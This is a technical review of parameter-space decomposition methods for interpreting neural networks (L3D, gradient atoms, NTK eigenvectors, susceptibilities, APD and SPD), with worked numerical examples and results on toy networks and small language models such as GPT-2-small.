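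The high error for the squaring network is probably largely due to the setting of k. With five subnetworks and a 10 percent limit, an input gets half a subnetwork on average. When L3D had three subnetworks for the five squares, it learned three of the squares and omitted the other two. This is better than blending them, as an averaged matrix tends to do. But training still pools the error over each batch, so a kind of input that appears once in 10,000 examples adds little to that error and may never get a subnetwork.

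The language model had 8 million parameters and wrote simple children's stories. L3D decomposed the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention block together, so a single subnetwork could span all four. One subnetwork had its largest effects after "Once upon", another after "Thank", and a third where the next word was "other" or "head", as in "shook his head". Most of the full set of subnetworks also seemed interpretable to Chrisman and colleagues, but they call these results mainly qualitative and picked their ten main examples by hand.

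L3D has been applied to attention, but the analysis covers only which texts and next words each subnetwork affects, not whether a subnetwork changes where the heads attend or what they copy. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether we learn more from a circuit than from a feature if we can describe only the circuit's end result. They also ask whether a decomposition should include "scaffolding" that every output needs, since their definition is meant to find subnetworks that are active on only some inputs.

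Rosser (2026) applied sparse coding to the gradients of a larger model, Gemma-3 4B, in *Gradient Atoms*. Rosser fine-tuned the model by training small matrices added to the query and value projections, then computed one gradient for each of 5,000 training documents. Sparse coding produced 500 fixed directions, with coefficients that varied by document. Rosser measured each direction's coherence, the average cosine between the gradients of the documents that use it most, and only 43 directions scored above 0.1. The most coherent directions corresponded to types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic.

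Moving the weights along one direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent, and moving them the opposite way cut it to zero. This is stronger evidence of control than L3D has for a language model, but the directions lie in the added matrices, so they describe only what fine-tuning changed, not the original weights. The method also partly brings back the averaging problem. Before the sparse coding, it projects each gradient onto the 50 directions of highest curvature in each added matrix, as estimated by EK-FAC over the whole training set, and this may discard directions that matter for only a few documents.

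### The matrix of inner products

Another approach is to compare the gradients with one another. As before, let each row of M be the gradient for one of n inputs. The averaged matrix MᵀM/n has a row and a column for every weight. Multiplying in the other order gives K = MMᵀ, which has a row and a column for every input. Its entry K_ij is the inner product of the gradients for inputs i and j. When the gradients are those of the model's outputs, K is the empirical neural tangent kernel.

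The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from the factor n. If Kψ = μψ, multiplying both sides by Mᵀ gives

(MᵀM)(Mᵀψ) = μ(Mᵀψ)

so Mᵀψ is an eigenvector of the averaged matrix, with eigenvalue μ/n. The vector ψ has one entry per input. Inputs with large entries of the same sign have gradients that point partly the same way along Mᵀψ, so ψ identifies the inputs that share a direction in the weights.

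Unlike the averaged matrix, K keeps the inputs separate, but it doesn't record which weights each gradient involves, because rotating all the gradients together leaves their inner products unchanged. In the earlier example with three kinds of gradient at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the averaged matrix was the same in every direction. K distinguishes the three kinds because the inner products are 1 within a kind and 0.5 or −0.5 between kinds.

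The eigenvectors of K can still mix mechanisms. For one input at 0 degrees and one at 60, K has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5s off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, twice those of the averaged matrix (0.75 and 0.25), and both eigenvectors weight the two inputs equally. Clustering the inputs by their inner products would separate them, and is generally safer than interpreting each eigenvector on its own.

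In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) looked for features in the kernel's eigenvectors, starting with networks that add two numbers modulo 29. These networks are known to use Fourier features, which are sine and cosine waves of the numbers. In an MLP, the top 56 eigenvectors spanned almost the same space as the waves of the two separate numbers, and the next 56 spanned almost the same space as the waves of their sum and difference. The overlap with the waves of the sum was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

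The first match existed before training, because an untrained network's kernel links any two inputs that share a number, so it is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The second match is more informative because it grew as the network learned to generalise.

Lin also tested a one-layer transformer with four heads. For the value and output weights, the top five eigenvectors overlapped with the expected waves by 3.86 out of 4, compared with 0.16 for random vectors. These weights determine what a head copies, so the result doesn't cover how attention is directed. In the pretrained language model Gemma-3-270M, Lin used only the MLP output matrices and compared their eigenvectors with principal components of the activations. The eigenvectors identified 13 of 14 grammatical features of the next word better than the principal components did. For nouns, the eigenvectors scored 0.994 and the principal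 components 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Most of these gains are modest, and Lin acknowledges that the results are correlational. Each eigenvector has a matching direction in the weights, Mᵀψ, which is the same for every input. Lin did not test whether moving the weights along this direction changes how the model uses nouns.

### Susceptibilities

Singular learning theory studies how far a network's weights can move without raising its loss. In this tradition, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured how a chosen part of a network, such as one attention head, responds to a small shift in the data. They hold all the other weights still and sample many settings of the head's weights near the trained values, with a preference for settings that keep the overall loss L low. For a token y that follows a context x, the head's susceptibility is

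χ = −Cov[L, ℓ_xy − L]

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Up to a constant, χ is the rate at which the average of L over the samples, measured on the original data, would change if the data contained slightly more of this token in this context.

Suppose two equally likely settings of the head raise L by 0.1 and 0.3, and raise the token's loss by 0.2 and 0.8. The variance of L is 0.01 and its covariance with the token's loss is 0.03, so χ is 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token. If the token's loss is instead 0.2 lower at the second setting than at the first, χ is +0.02, and they would say that the head suppresses the token.

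A simplified case shows how susceptibility relates to curvature. If the samples spread equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, and each loss is quadratic, the first-order terms cancel and

χ = −½σ⁴ tr(H(H_xy − H))

Here H is the average curvature matrix for the head's weights, H_xy is the curvature matrix for this one token, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The susceptibility keeps inputs separate, but it compares each one with the average. For the memorized passage in the previous section, the private direction would add only 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01, to tr(H H_xy), while the shared direction would add 1. Susceptibilities may therefore miss rare structure that is lost in an average.

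Baker and colleagues tested a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads and no MLPs. One pattern shared by all the heads accounted for 95 percent of the variation in susceptibility in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It seemed to reflect the division of text into words. The second pattern accounted for less than 2 percent, but in all four training runs it separated the model's induction circuit, a known group of heads that continue repeated sequences, from the other heads. Wang and Murfet, in *Patterning* (2026), then sped up or delayed the circuit's formation by reweighting the training data along this pattern.

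Later work describes each token by its susceptibilities across all the heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by their 16 susceptibilities in a model of the same size. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, while different variable names after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 50.8 percent matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on a related model. Tokens in the same cluster still had similar susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though clustering tokens directly by their susceptibilities in those models gave fewer clusters.

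These clusters are groups of inputs. The groups of weights are whole attention heads, which the researchers chose in advance, so only the response to each token varies. The method is useful for finding which inputs a model treats alike, and so for choosing the subsets on which to compare curvature. It doesn't divide a head into mechanisms, and because it gives one number for all of a head's matrices, it doesn't separate the attention pattern from what the head copies.

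### Small changes and removals

Like curvature, these methods describe only small changes to the weights, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two sources, and a query-key component makes the first source's score 6 higher than the second's. The first source then gets 99.8 percent of the attention, and a small change in the scores barely affects that share. Extending the gradient to removing the component entirely predicts that the share will fall by about 1.5 percentage points, but it actually falls to 50 percent. A method based on gradients may therefore overlook query and key weights on the inputs where the head attends almost entirely to one source.

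Chrisman and colleagues recognise this as a basic limit of L3D and suspect that local measurements work as well as they do because large models have more weights than they need. Their interventions on toy networks were encouraging. Moving the squaring network's weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the relevant output, and other outputs began to change only after a larger move. For susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility on a token and the change in that token's loss after removing the head. They took this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that susceptibilities can't replace a removal test.

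Evidence from a larger model is mixed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied all 144 attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's total Fisher curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect, largely because both followed a trend across the whole model. Curvature was therefore a better guide to when components became important than to which ones did. However, terms involving two components tracked the interactions that appeared when both were removed, so a fuller description of the loss geometry can recover some of what single gradients miss.

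Ji and colleagues also question whether the usual sampling stays close to the trained weights. At standard settings in Pythia-1B, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. They weren't estimating susceptibilities, but susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampler, so estimates from large models need a check that the sampled weights give nearly the same outputs as the trained ones.

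L3D also makes it hard to remove a subnetwork. Removing a part outright requires parts that sum to the network's weights. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out, L3D reconstructs gradients rather than weights, so its subnetworks need not add up to the network. Each subnetwork is only a direction, and the method doesn't determine how much of it the trained weights contain. In the toy autoencoder, Chrisman and colleagues could switch a computation off by moving far enough along its direction, but they had to try several distances to find one that worked.

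## Choosing components for each input by attribution

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues proposed in January 2025, divides a network into parts that sum to its weights. These parts are the parameter components described in the first section, written P₁, …, P_C below, and each has an entry for every weight. For each input, APD scores the components and runs the network again with only the highest-scoring ones.

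### Scores, selection and losses

Removing component c moves the weights from their trained values θ* to θ* − P_c. If the network's d outputs responded in a straight line, output f_o would fall by the inner product of its gradient with P_c. The attribution score is the root mean square of these estimates over the outputs:

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o (∇f_o(x, θ*) · P_c)² )

The gradients take one forward run and one backward pass per output, and the scores of all the components use the same gradients. APD then pools the scores from a batch of inputs and keeps the largest, the same batch top-k step as in L3D. With s_c(x) = 1 for a component that it keeps on input x and 0 for the rest, the second run uses the weights

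κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) P_c

Training adjusts the components to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

Faithfulness = Σ_i (θ*_i − Σ_c P_c,i)²

Minimality = D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)))

Simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l,m |λ_c,l,m|^p

The faithfulness loss makes the components sum to the trained weights. The minimality loss uses a distance D, such as the squared error, to make the second run match the first. In the simplicity loss, λ_c,l,m is the m-th singular value of component c's matrix in layer l, and p is at most 1, so the loss favours low-rank matrices. Biases are not decomposed and are always on. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also matched hidden activations, because a few components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

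They derive these losses from the idea that the best decomposition gives the shortest description of what runs on each input. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and recording how strongly each rank-one piece acts takes 8 bits. Describing two pieces that both act on an input takes 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits if they are separate components and 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits if they are merged into one. If only one piece acts, the separate version takes 18 bits and the merged version still takes 26. Merging therefore shortens the description on average when both pieces act on more than 44 percent of the inputs that use either. What counts as one mechanism thus depends on the data and on the chosen precision. Using 20 bits instead of 8 to record each strength would raise the threshold to 67 percent.

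### How this answers the objection

APD directly addresses the selection objection because the components P_c are fixed, while the list of components in use, s_c(x), is chosen separately for each input. It also partly addresses the averaging objection, since it selects components before it averages.

Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 1. Its output equals the first weight on one kind of input and the second weight on the other. The components (2, 0) and (0, 1) sum to the weights, but so do (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). If APD keeps one component per input, the first pair gives the correct outputs, 2 and 1. With the second pair, APD keeps (1.5, 1.5) and outputs 1.5 on both kinds of input. Both pairs have zero faithfulness loss, but only the first has zero minimality loss.

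APD can select components only after it has the full model's output and gradients, so its list explains a run that has already happened. A router, by contrast, chooses experts before they run. Batch top-k also makes APD's list depend on the other inputs in the batch. A component with a score of 0.3 may be kept when the other scores are low and dropped when they are high. A fixed cut-off score would avoid this dependence.

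The top-k test is also weaker than the condition that rules out the lookup table in the first section. That condition covers every combination of unused components, removed wholly or partly. There are too many combinations to check, so APD relies on the attribution scores as an estimate.

### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of small network for which they thought they knew the right components.

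| Network | Size | Expected components | What APD found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10 | One per feature | Nearly exact directions, but 7 to 11 percent too short |
| Compressed computation | 100 inputs, 50 neurons in one layer | One per input | A match for each input, with some components partly handling a second |
| Cross-layer computation | 100 inputs, 25 neurons in each of two layers | One per input, across both layers | Similar, but more components handled two inputs |

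The superposition network compresses its features with a matrix W and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each feature is active only 5 percent of the time. When just one is active, the network needs only that feature's column of W, so the columns are the natural components. The average cosine similarity between each column and the closest learned component was 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger. Singular value decomposition could not have found all of these components, since it gives at most 2 for the smaller network and 10 for the larger, fewer than the number of columns. The learned components were shorter than the columns, and Braun and colleagues suspect this is because the simplicity and minimality losses conflict.

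In the compressed computation network, each output should equal x_i + ReLU(x_i), and each input is active 1 percent of the time. Braun and colleagues tested the components by removing half of them at a time. The output error rose slightly when they spared the components for the active inputs, and sharply when they removed those too. This test gives better evidence than the attribution scores alone, although the errors also showed that some components were partly used for a second input.

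It is no longer clear what the correct decomposition of this network is. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, applied a successor to APD and again found one component per input in the matrix that feeds into the neurons. But in the matrix applied to the neurons' outputs, they found a single component of rank 50, where APD had found about 100 separate ones. They believe APD split this matrix incorrectly because of a poor choice of k.

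It is also unclear whether the network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. A residual connection carries the inputs past the MLP, and because the random embedding directions overlap slightly, a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. The MLP can lower its loss by correcting this leakage. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) removed the leakage and found that the network then did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) leaves out the residual connection and penalises large errors more heavily. The resulting network does seem to compute more functions than it has neurons, so it would be a better test for APD.

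A fourth experiment by Braun and colleagues, in an appendix, is closer to the problem of gates. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute four functions of one number, each using 10 neurons and switched on by its own control bit. The selected components alone reproduced the original outputs almost perfectly, and most weights went to the right component, but some of the output weights ended up in the wrong one. So matching the output doesn't guarantee that the parts are right. They picked this result from many runs, and small changes to the settings led to very different decompositions.

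### Cost and sensitivity to settings

Each component can take as much memory as the whole network. For the 67-million-parameter language model in the first section, 9,972 full-size components would require storing about 670 billion numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, the memory grows with the square of the network's size. Storing components in low-rank form would take less memory. But even with newer methods, decomposing large models "requires vast compute", according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey).

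Choosing k is harder. Braun and colleagues used k = 1.28 for the compressed computation network, although on average only one of its 100 inputs is active in each example. In a batch of 2,048 examples, this keeps 2,621 components for about 2,048 active inputs. The number of active inputs varies, so with k = 1 some batches would have more active inputs than components kept, which encourages APD to put two functions into one component.

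Because APD has to fill the 570 or so spare places, it also learns to spread some functions over several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component per example, the error was large for some inputs. Retraining with k = 1 reduced this problem but produced more components that handled two inputs. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer of the two-layer network largely solved both problems. The researchers knew how many inputs were active on average in these toy networks, but nobody knows the equivalent number for a language model.

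The results also depend on how the losses are weighted. Braun and colleagues gave the simplicity loss a weight of 0.7 in the smaller superposition network and 20 in the larger one, but did not test systematically whether one setting would have worked for both. They had less trouble tuning APD on their larger toy networks and hoped that this trend would continue. But Bushnaq and colleagues later reported that APD failed on a superposition network with an extra identity matrix in the middle and struggled with a three-layer version of the cross-layer network. They were presenting a replacement for APD, but they were also among its creators, so they probably knew how to tune it. The post *attribution based parameter decomposition* had already described the prototype as too sensitive for language models.

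### When the gradient is near zero

As with L3D, APD's gradient-based scores can understate the importance of query and key weights when a head attends almost entirely to one source. None of the toy networks has attention, so experiments on them could not measure how badly this affects the selection of components.

Suppose an attention head reads from two sources, with a value of 10 at the first and 0 at the second. Component P₁ makes the first source's attention score 8 higher than the second's. P₂ supplies 9.5 of the first source's value, and P₃ supplies the other 0.5. The first source gets 99.97 percent of the attention, so the head's output is about 10.

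| Component | Attribution score | Actual fall in output when removed |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ (directs attention) | 0.03 | 5.0 |
| P₂ (most of the value) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| P₃ (the rest of the value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If APD keeps two components, it chooses P₂ and P₃. Without P₁, the head divides its attention equally and outputs 5. Keeping P₁ and P₂ would have given 9.5. The minimality loss penalizes the error, but its gradient reaches only P₂ and P₃, the components in the second run. Training may therefore change the wrong components to make up for the missing P₁.

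The error is much smaller when the attention is less one-sided. If P₁ gave the first source a lead of 1 instead of 8, its attribution would be 1.97, close to the actual fall of 2.31.

A closed gate causes the same problem as the inactive ReLU neuron described earlier. Suppose a neuron in a gated MLP has the value 5, and its gate's pre-activation is −8, made up of −10 from one component and +2 from the others. The Swish gate is then about −0.003, so the neuron outputs almost nothing. The −10 component keeps the gate closed and has an attribution of about 0.12, but removing it raises the output to 8.8.

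This failure also occurs in real language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate how the output would change if one activation took its value from another prompt. In Pythia-12B, they found many queries and keys that mattered but received low scores, often where the replacement greatly changed the attention. They correct this by recalculating the attention pattern exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which would give P₁ the correct score of 5.0 in the example above. Correcting all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

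Kramár and colleagues found a second kind of failure, separate from saturation, that occurs when an activation's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers. The true effect is 0.1, but overestimating the indirect part by 10 percent gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01. Attribution patching still did better than the other fast methods they tested, so gradients remain a useful first filter. They recommend checking the highest-scoring activations by actually replacing them, and testing random groups of the others for missed effects.

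Correcting only the softmax may not be enough. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, rather than from the nonlinearity at the altered activation, and uses second derivatives to correct it. Its tests changed single tokens in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The finding could still be consistent with Kramár and colleagues' results, because queries and keys, unlike most other activations, feed directly into a softmax.

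Attention scores can also have small gradients when no single source dominates. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyses the gradient of an output z with respect to the attention score a_j of source j:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here s_j is the source's share of the attention, and g_j is the gradient of z with respect to that share. If the head attends to several sources that affect the output equally, the differences in the brackets are close to zero. Suppose two sources with the value 10 each get 49.5 percent of the attention, and a third with the value 0 gets 1 percent. One component raises the first source's score, and another raises the second's. Each component has an attribution of about 0.19, and removing either lowers the output by only about 0.1, because attention shifts to the other source. Removing both lowers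 it by 3.2, so, as with the redundant neurons described earlier, the effect appears only when both are removed together.

For saturated nonlinearities, Braun and colleagues suggest integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points as a component goes from absent to fully present. This would give P₁ in the first attention example the correct score of 5.0, but so would a single run without P₁. They also suggest learning, during training, how far each component can be scaled down on each input, and Bushnaq and colleagues built their successor method on that idea.

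## Learning which components each input needs

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, replaces APD's gradient scores with a trained predictor. For each input, the predictor estimates how far each component of the weights could be removed without changing the output. Training tests these estimates by removing components at random. Unlike APD's scores, this test doesn't depend on the gradient at the trained weights, which can be close to zero for a critical component.

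### Subcomponents, importances and masks

SPD starts by splitting each weight matrix W into C rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the rank of W, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a subcomponent has 2,000 parameters, whereas an APD component has a million. As in APD, a faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the trained weights.

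Each subcomponent has its own predictor, a very small MLP γ_c with one hidden layer. It reads a single number, V_cᵀa, which measures how strongly the activations a entering the matrix point along V_c. Its output is the causal importance

g_c(x) = σ_H(γ_c(V_cᵀa))

where σ_H clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay fully on. An importance of 0.95 means that up to 5 percent of it can go, and an importance of 0 means that any amount can.

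SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and computes its ablation mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

With an importance of 0.2 and a random number of 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The network runs again on the same input with the masked weights W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, and two losses pull against each other:

Reconstruction = D(f(x, W′), f(x, W))

Importance = Σ_c g_c(x)^p

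The reconstruction loss penalises any change in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough. But they added a second version of this loss that masks one matrix at a time, because masking all the matrices at once gives a noisy signal. Without the importance loss, the predictors could output 1 for every subcomponent and match the original output perfectly.

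Suppose three subcomponents add 5, 2 and −2 to an output, for a total of 5. Removing the last two together changes nothing, so selecting only the first would pass a test that removes all the unselected subcomponents at once. In SPD, if the importances are 1, 0 and 0 and the random numbers for the last two are 0.9 and 0.3, the output is 5 + 1.8 − 0.6 = 6.2. Over many draws, the average squared error is about 0.67, and it reaches zero only if the importances of the last two are both 1. SPD therefore counts both as needed on this input, even though their effects cancel.

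The importance loss has a weight β, which decides how small an effect SPD ignores. Take a single subcomponent that contributes y to the output, with squared error and p = 1. The average error is y²(1 − g)²/3, and adding the penalty βg gives a minimum at

g = 1 − 3β/(2y²)

or at zero if this formula is negative. With β = 0.003, the value that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest network, a contribution of 1 gets an importance of about 0.996. A contribution below about 0.067 gets zero. The importance is thus a fact about the network and also about the error that the researcher is willing to accept.

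### Why random removal replaces top-k

SPD replaces APD's k with β, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD is much less sensitive to the choice of β than APD is to the choice of k. Training can also correct a wrong selection more easily in SPD, because a subcomponent with an importance of 0 still has an average mask of 0.5 and so still gets a training signal. SPD also drops APD's loss on the size of the components. Bushnaq and colleagues think that loss made APD's components too short.

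Random removal also helps with saturated attention. In the earlier example, component P₁ gave one source a lead of 8 in the attention scores. Deleting P₁ lowered the output by 5, but its gradient attribution was only 0.03. If SPD wrongly gave P₁ an importance of 0, a mask of 0.5 would leave a lead of 4 and barely change the output, but a mask of 0.1 would leave a lead of 0.8 and lower the output from 10 to about 6.9. The average squared error over all masks is about 2.4, compared with 25 for complete deletion, so random masks give a weaker signal than deletion but a much stronger one than the gradient.

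The most important reason for the randomness is to keep the predictors from performing the network's computation. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* illustrates this with a matrix that passes a two-dimensional input through unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and most inputs need both. An incorrect decomposition could instead have many subcomponents whose directions are spread around a circle, with predictors that switch on only the one closest to the input. This gives nearly the right output with one active subcomponent, so it looks better than the correct decomposition. As in the lookup table described earlier, inactive fillers make the subcomponents sum to the original matrix.

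With four such directions, 45 degrees apart, the sum is twice the original matrix, so the fillers must subtract one copy of it. For the input (1, 0), the subcomponent at 0 degrees alone gives the correct output. If the random masks are 0.8 for the subcomponent at 45 degrees, 0.2 for the one at 135 degrees, and 0.9 for the filler that acts on the first coordinate, the output becomes (0.6, 0.3) instead of (1, 0), and the reconstruction loss penalises the error. The correct decomposition has no fillers that could contribute to such an error.

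Random masks rarely hit the worst combinations, however, which is why later work also searches for masks that do the most damage.

### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to the toy networks from the APD paper and to harder versions of them.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Cosine similarity 0.998, lengths about 10 percent short | Cosine similarity 1.000, length ratio 0.993 |
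| Superposition, 40 features in 10 dimensions | Cosine similarity 0.996, lengths about 10 percent short | Cosine similarity 1.000, length ratio 1.010 |
| Both, with an extra identity matrix | Failed | All features, plus 2 or 10 subcomponents for the identity matrix |
| Compressed computation, 100 inputs | One component per input, some partly handling a second | One input-side subcomponent per input, plus one output block of rank 50 |
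| Cross-layer computation, three layers | Struggled | 102 input-side components across the layers, plus one output block of rank 51 |

Of the 20 subcomponents available in the smallest network, SPD used five and shrank the rest to almost nothing. It found two subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity matrix, and both were needed on almost every input. This matrix is a useful test because a method that prefers sparse descriptions might instead split it into one part per feature. Many other pairs of subcomponents have the same sum, so neither of the two means much alone, and they have to be grouped into one component. The grouping was obvious in these networks.

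The identity matrix also shows that mechanisms can be hard to separate when every input uses them. In a discussion of their later language-model paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if every position of every prompt used all of them.

In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects on the neurons were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not understand why. The results for the deeper networks depended on the random starting point. With β set too high in the compressed computation network, the output block split into roughly one subcomponent per input, which looked like an arbitrary splitting of a single mechanism. They later traced most of this splitting to an implementation choice that let masks fall slightly below zero, and it largely disappeared when they prevented negative masks.

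A commenter on the post that announced SPD considered the single output block a failure, arguing that if an MLP computes many things at once, each result should have its own subcomponent that writes it back. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that writing each result back separately is very noisy, so using the output matrix as one linear map usually works best. This is plausible, but they conceded that the compressed computation network was not as good a testbed as they had hoped. No matrix in these experiments needed more subcomponents than its larger dimension. They were fairly confident that SPD could go beyond that limit, but had no toy network that showed it directly.

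### Extending the method to sequences

None of these toy networks has attention. In November 2025, Christensen and Riggs adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a predictor that reads only one position may receive nearly the same activations at both occurrences of "bank" and so has to give them the same importance. But the second occurrence probably matters more for the word "manager", because the model attends to it more.

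Their solution is a small, single-head attention layer that gathers information from the whole sequence before the predictors run. It also gives the predictors each token's position. With the extra layer, training ran at six steps per second on sequences of 1,024 tokens, compared with nine for the original predictors.

They tested this version on a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence has 64 tokens, with a special marker token at a random place and again at the end. The model must output the token that followed the first marker. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and so records that the marker came before it. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity.

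SPD recovered this circuit with very few subcomponents. The query and key matrices of both layers each needed one, as did the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, but only about five at a time. The subcomponents were mostly important at the expected positions. For example, the first layer's query subcomponent mattered at the token after the marker and almost nowhere else.

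The selected subcomponents reproduced the model's output almost exactly, but not all of its attention patterns. The divergence from the original pattern (zero is a perfect match) was 0.002 in the second layer and 0.385 in the first. Christensen and Riggs trained the decomposition only on the final output, so some of the first-layer mismatch may come from positions that don't affect the answer. Still, a selection can preserve the output without preserving every attention pattern, so anyone explaining the patterns has to check them separately.

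### Two sentences in GPT-2-small

Christensen and Riggs also decomposed GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first MLP of this decomposition, which used 96 subcomponents, two were active only on Bryant's name, one for his first name and one for his last, and another was active only on "Woods". Removing their directions from the original weights made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on a set of 100 other facts. For Bryant, the largest drop required removing both directions. The edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

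These edits are good evidence that the directions matter, because Christensen and Riggs made them in the original model. The evidence that the 96 subcomponents describe the model's own computation is weaker, because two sentences use so little of the network that a decomposition could contain a shortcut the model doesn't use. A few new subcomponents in the last layer could produce "golf", while unused parts keep the sum equal to the original weights. Christensen and Riggs saw signs of this. The last layer kept more active subcomponents than it should have, while the other layers stayed very sparse. They reduced the problem by masking a random subset of layers and leaving the others intact, so that a shortcut could not rely on any particular layer.

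The predictors in this experiment read the full activations at one position and did not use the new attention layer, so the experiment doesn't test their solution for sequences on a real model. Counting subcomponents is also misleading for attention. If a head's query and key matrices have no active subcomponents, all its scores are zero, but the head still runs and attends equally to every available position. For this reason, Christensen and Riggs did not compare the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning methods.

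### Whether the explanation has moved into the predictor

SPD describes each run with simple fixed parts and a list of which parts matter, but the list comes from a trained network that reads the activations. One can object that the hard part of the explanation, how the computation changes with the input, has moved from the model's attention and gates into another network that nobody has explained.

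This objection is weak for the toy networks. A predictor with 16 hidden neurons has only 49 parameters and takes a single value as input, so one can plot its output as a curve. In the superposition network, these curves are roughly thresholds, which gives a simple and complete rule: a subcomponent matters when its reading direction is present strongly enough.

For the 67-million-parameter language model, Bushnaq and colleagues instead used a single eight-layer transformer as the predictor. It reads the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every position. By our calculation, its eight layers hold about 400 million weights, while the matrices it helps to explain hold about 28 million. The predictor also reads later positions in the text. This is sensible because a value computed at one position may matter only if a later position attends to it, but it means that the predicted importance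 of a component at one position can depend on later text that the language model cannot use there.

A list of this kind also has ample room to encode the next token. There are about 2¹⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 205 subcomponents out of 9,972, so one position's list could in principle hold about 1,400 bits, and specifying the next token takes fewer than 16. The lists surely use only a small part of this capacity.

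The reply is that a subcomponent's importance is defined by how removing it affects the output, and the predictor only estimates this. If an estimate is too low, the masks remove too much and the output changes, while the importance loss pushes down estimates that are too high. Anyone can test the predictor's list of important subcomponents by removing the others and running the model, without knowing how the predictor made the list. Goodfire therefore calls the subcomponents "our actual decomposition" and treats the predictor as an auxiliary model. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* concludes that the predictor can be as sophisticated as one likes, because the random masks prevent it from helping to produce the output.

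This is a good reply to the objection that the predictor does the computing, provided that the outputs stay the same under the masks. In the language model, they stay only approximately the same. Bushnaq and colleagues measured a loss of 2.72 with all subcomponents on and 2.84 with random masks. So the masks limit how much the predictor can contribute, but we can't say that it contributes nothing.

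The definition by removal also doesn't always give a single answer. In the earlier redundancy example, a later layer needs a signal of at least 1, and two neurons each supply 1. Suppose a separate subcomponent drives each neuron. Importances of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all pass every mask test. The even split passes because the two masks then always add up to at least 1. If the penalty's exponent p is 2, the even split has the lower penalty. If p is below 1, relying on a single subcomponent does, and if p is 1, the penalties are equal. When options have equal penalties, the predictor's choice between them gives no information about the network.

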